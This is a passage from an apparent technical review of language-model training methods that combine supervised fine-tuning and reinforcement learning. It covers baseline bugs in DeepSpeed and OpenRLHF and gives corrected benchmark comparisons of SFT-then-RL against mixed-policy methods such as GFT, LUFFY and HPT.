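GFT retained these abilities about as well as GRPO did, and much better than SFT did. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT's KL divergence from the base model was also close to GRPO's. But all three tests resemble the mathematics used in training, and none measures whether the model can still follow instructions, an ability that SFT often damaged in other studies.

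The "Pass@k" scores in *GFT* give no evidence that the method preserves different ways of solving a problem. *GFT* reports an average of 62.2 at "Pass@128" and 61.9 at "Pass@256", but true pass@k should rise with $k$. The individual scores also nearly match the model's ordinary accuracies, so these figures are probably average accuracies over many samples.

Finally, the developers ran GRPO after different kinds of initial training. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO alone, while GFT followed by GRPO improved more on the harder tests. SFT, then GFT, then GRPO gave the best results, so GFT has so far been most useful as the middle stage. The developers explain that GFT doesn't replace SFT, which supplies a reliable starting point and answer format. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, the reward and the larger model's answers.

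The GFT paper reports tests only on mathematics and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It includes no tests on new facts, even though it presents GFT as a method for efficient knowledge injection. GFT gives unlikely tokens only a weak gradient, which is a reason to doubt that it would teach new facts well. Self-distillation, another way to train with a single objective, can give a strong gradient to a name that the student would almost never have written.

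### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Claims that a combined objective beats SFT followed by RL depend on how well the researchers ran SFT. Limozin and colleagues found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models, and another in training programs including OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

The DeepSpeed bug affected training that kept the optimizer, which calculates the weight updates, in ordinary computer memory to save space on the graphics processors. A training program often splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. If it split 64 demonstrations into eight parts of eight, DeepSpeed copied only the first part's gradient to the optimizer, so the other 56 had no effect on the update. The bug entered the library in September 2024.

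DeepSpeed's developers accepted Limozin and colleagues' correction, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. Its description confirms that the library dropped the later gradients. A second correction, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, addresses a related fault in a different configuration, where the library kept only the last gradient.

The other bug gave tokens unequal weight. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all tokens is 1.1. The faulty code averaged the two averages and got 1.5, so each token in the shorter part counted nine times as much as each token in the longer one.

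To measure the effects, Limozin and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug corrected separately and with both corrected. They averaged three training runs over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro:

| SFT program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Token weighting corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimizer corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| A separate program, verl | 53.8 |

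The corrected program and the separate one agree, which is strong evidence that the bugs caused the low scores. The bugs affected only one side of the published comparisons, because the mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed.

LUFFY used the affected software for SFT, and Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, but its exact configuration hasn't been released, and HPT gives few details of its SFT setup, so Limozin and colleagues assume that both had the same problem. SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. It was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than the others, a larger batch and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced it, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the settings that LUFFY and ReLIFT used.

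### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with corrected SFT, using three passes over 46,000 verified solutions by DeepSeek-R1, followed by 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems. All five mixed-policy methods used this dataset too. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Method | Source of the scores | Mathematics | Other subjects |
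|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Three new runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | New runs | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | Three new runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | Developers' report | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | Developers' report | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | Developers' report | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | Developers' report | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY | One new run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | One new run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

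In mathematics, the corrected two-stage pipeline scored 3.8 points higher than the best mixed-policy method, and corrected SFT alone nearly matched HPT. In Lv and colleagues' original comparison, SFT scored 44.5 and SFT followed by GRPO scored 46.5, so HPT's 52.7 looked like a large improvement. The corrected pipeline scores more than ten points above the original 46.5.

The second stage was important outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the SFT model scored 24.6, about what guessing would give, and RL on mathematics raised the score to 40.6. Much of that gain could come from clearer or shorter answers, since RL also reduced the average length of the training rollouts from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

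Limozin and colleagues report that the pipeline can outperform competing methods with less compute, but this applies only to the version with 50 steps of RL. They estimate that this version took $3.6\times10^{19}$ floating-point operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, 500 steps of RL bring the total to about $1.4\times10^{20}$, roughly twice LUFFY's. The fairer comparison therefore uses the short version's mathematics score of 55.6, which is still 2.4 points above SRFT's.

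The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less mathematical training than Qwen2.5-Math. On five mathematics tests, the averages were:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 43.7 |
| HPT | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 17.0 |
| SRFT | 16.2 |
| ReLIFT | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 14.4 |

Here the pipeline leads by 22.2 points. LUFFY's developers reported an SFT baseline that averages only 7.1 on the same five tests, and Lv and colleagues reused it. A combined method could easily beat that baseline and still score far below a properly trained SFT model.

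The rewards during training suggest why. After SFT, the Llama model began RL with about 60% of its answers correct. LUFFY and ReLIFT began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Because most of their rollouts were wrong, the RL part had little to reinforce, and the model depended on the demonstrations to make progress.

The combined methods also made less use of the demonstrations. The separate SFT stage processed about 138,000 of them, counting repeats, while ReLIFT's 138 SFT updates processed fewer than 9,000. The learning rate may also have mattered. Limozin and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and a rate fifty times lower for RL. HPT applies both losses at a single rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, which is high for RL but low for SFT. SRFT's weak SFT baseline used that same rate, although its batch size and schedule also differed. A model trained on a combined objective may therefore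 learn less from each demonstration because the same training settings have to suit both kinds of update. Limozin and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

These results seem to contradict the finding in *GFT* that SFT followed by GRPO does worse than GRPO alone. A likely reason is the SFT data. Limozin and colleagues used long, verified solutions from a strong reasoning model, while *GFT* used NuminaMath.

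### What the corrected baseline leaves open

SRFT's reported average outside mathematics, 62.5, is still higher than the pipeline's 59.9. Most of this lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the pipeline 40.6. That test has only 198 questions, so one run has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Lv and colleagues also got lower scores when they wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code wasn't public. Their version scored 36.8 on GPQA-Diamond and averaged 44.2 in mathematics, compared with the reported 46.4 and 53.2. It may have been faulty, so these results make the size of SRFT's lead uncertain but don't rule out a lead.

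Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one random seed each. Their LUFFY run scored nearly four points below the published result in mathematics, so they may not have reproduced the method at its best. But the corrected pipeline also beats the published score, so the conclusion for LUFFY doesn't depend on the rerun. For the other three methods, they compared their own new results with published ones. The published Llama results for these three methods also used a simpler prompt, because LUFFY's developers had found that the model couldn't follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues' SFT model followed the full prompt without difficulty.

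All five methods start from a model that hasn't been through SFT, since they are meant to replace the separate SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-policy training might still help after a good SFT stage. GFT's best pipeline uses this order, but it wasn't compared with a corrected baseline of this kind.

### Later methods and baselines

RL baselines need tuning too. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 demonstrations and a large set of problems that had known answers but no worked solutions. Plain GRPO averaged 39.8 on six mathematics tests after they raised its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Given the same 128 demonstrations, CHORD scored 37.6, LUFFY 37.9, HPT 38.8 and ReLIFT 40.5.

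The paper's own method, FEST, scored 42.0 in one version and 42.4 in another. It runs GRPO on the problems without solutions. On the 128 problems with demonstrations, it makes each demonstration more likely and the model's own answer to the same question less likely, with a weight that falls as the model comes to favour the demonstration. Adding plain SFT on the demonstrations to GRPO, with a similar falling weight, scored 39.9, no real improvement over GRPO alone. The gain therefore depended on the contrast with the model's own answers, as it did in GFT.

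Yan and colleagues have no baseline that runs SFT and then RL. They found that SFT alone was not competitive with so few worked solutions, so a separate SFT stage may not be practical in this setting. FEST is therefore promising when worked solutions are scarce, but it doesn't rebut Limozin and colleagues, whose pipeline had 46,000.

Some later work supports separate stages. Liu and colleagues cite the corrected comparison and accept that carefully controlled SFT followed by RL is a strong baseline. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares ways to use solutions that have no written-out reasoning. Before a final stage of RL, one model was trained with SFT on a mixture that included these solutions, and another was trained with RL that rewarded it for reasoning its way to the next chunk of a solution. After that stage, the SFT route averaged 67.4 on six mathematics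 tests and the RL route averaged 64.2. The SFT route also did better on three broader tests and used less compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds that starting from SFT lowers the error that RL eventually reaches, although additional SFT helps less and less.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) takes an RL step and an SFT step from the same weights, then averages the two results. This improved pass@k, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, but gave a lower pass@1 than either method alone. *LAPO* (2026) averages the logits of an SFT model with those of the model being trained with RL. Replacing the SFT model with the original instruction-tuned one gave worse results throughout training, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the answer format learned in SFT. *TSRL* (2026)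 applies selective SFT to agents that learn a series of tasks, and uses verified outcomes to decide when the agent needs a demonstration.

The surveys don't treat a single objective as a settled solution either. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) list how to design a framework that fuses SFT and RL as an open question. Zhao and colleagues expect more progress from coordinating several training stages than from any one dominant objective.

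*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison than earlier mixed-policy papers. For the two-stage baseline, it trains six starting models, one for each combination of one, two or four passes over the supervised data and two learning rates, and keeps the one that scores best after RL. The combined method uses the same RL settings and adds between 4 and 64 supervised examples to each batch of 512 rollouts. It averages the loss over all tokens, so longer examples have more influence. With 64 examples of 4,000 tokens and 512 rollouts of 1,000 tokens, the examples would supply a third of the tokens but only a ninth of the texts.
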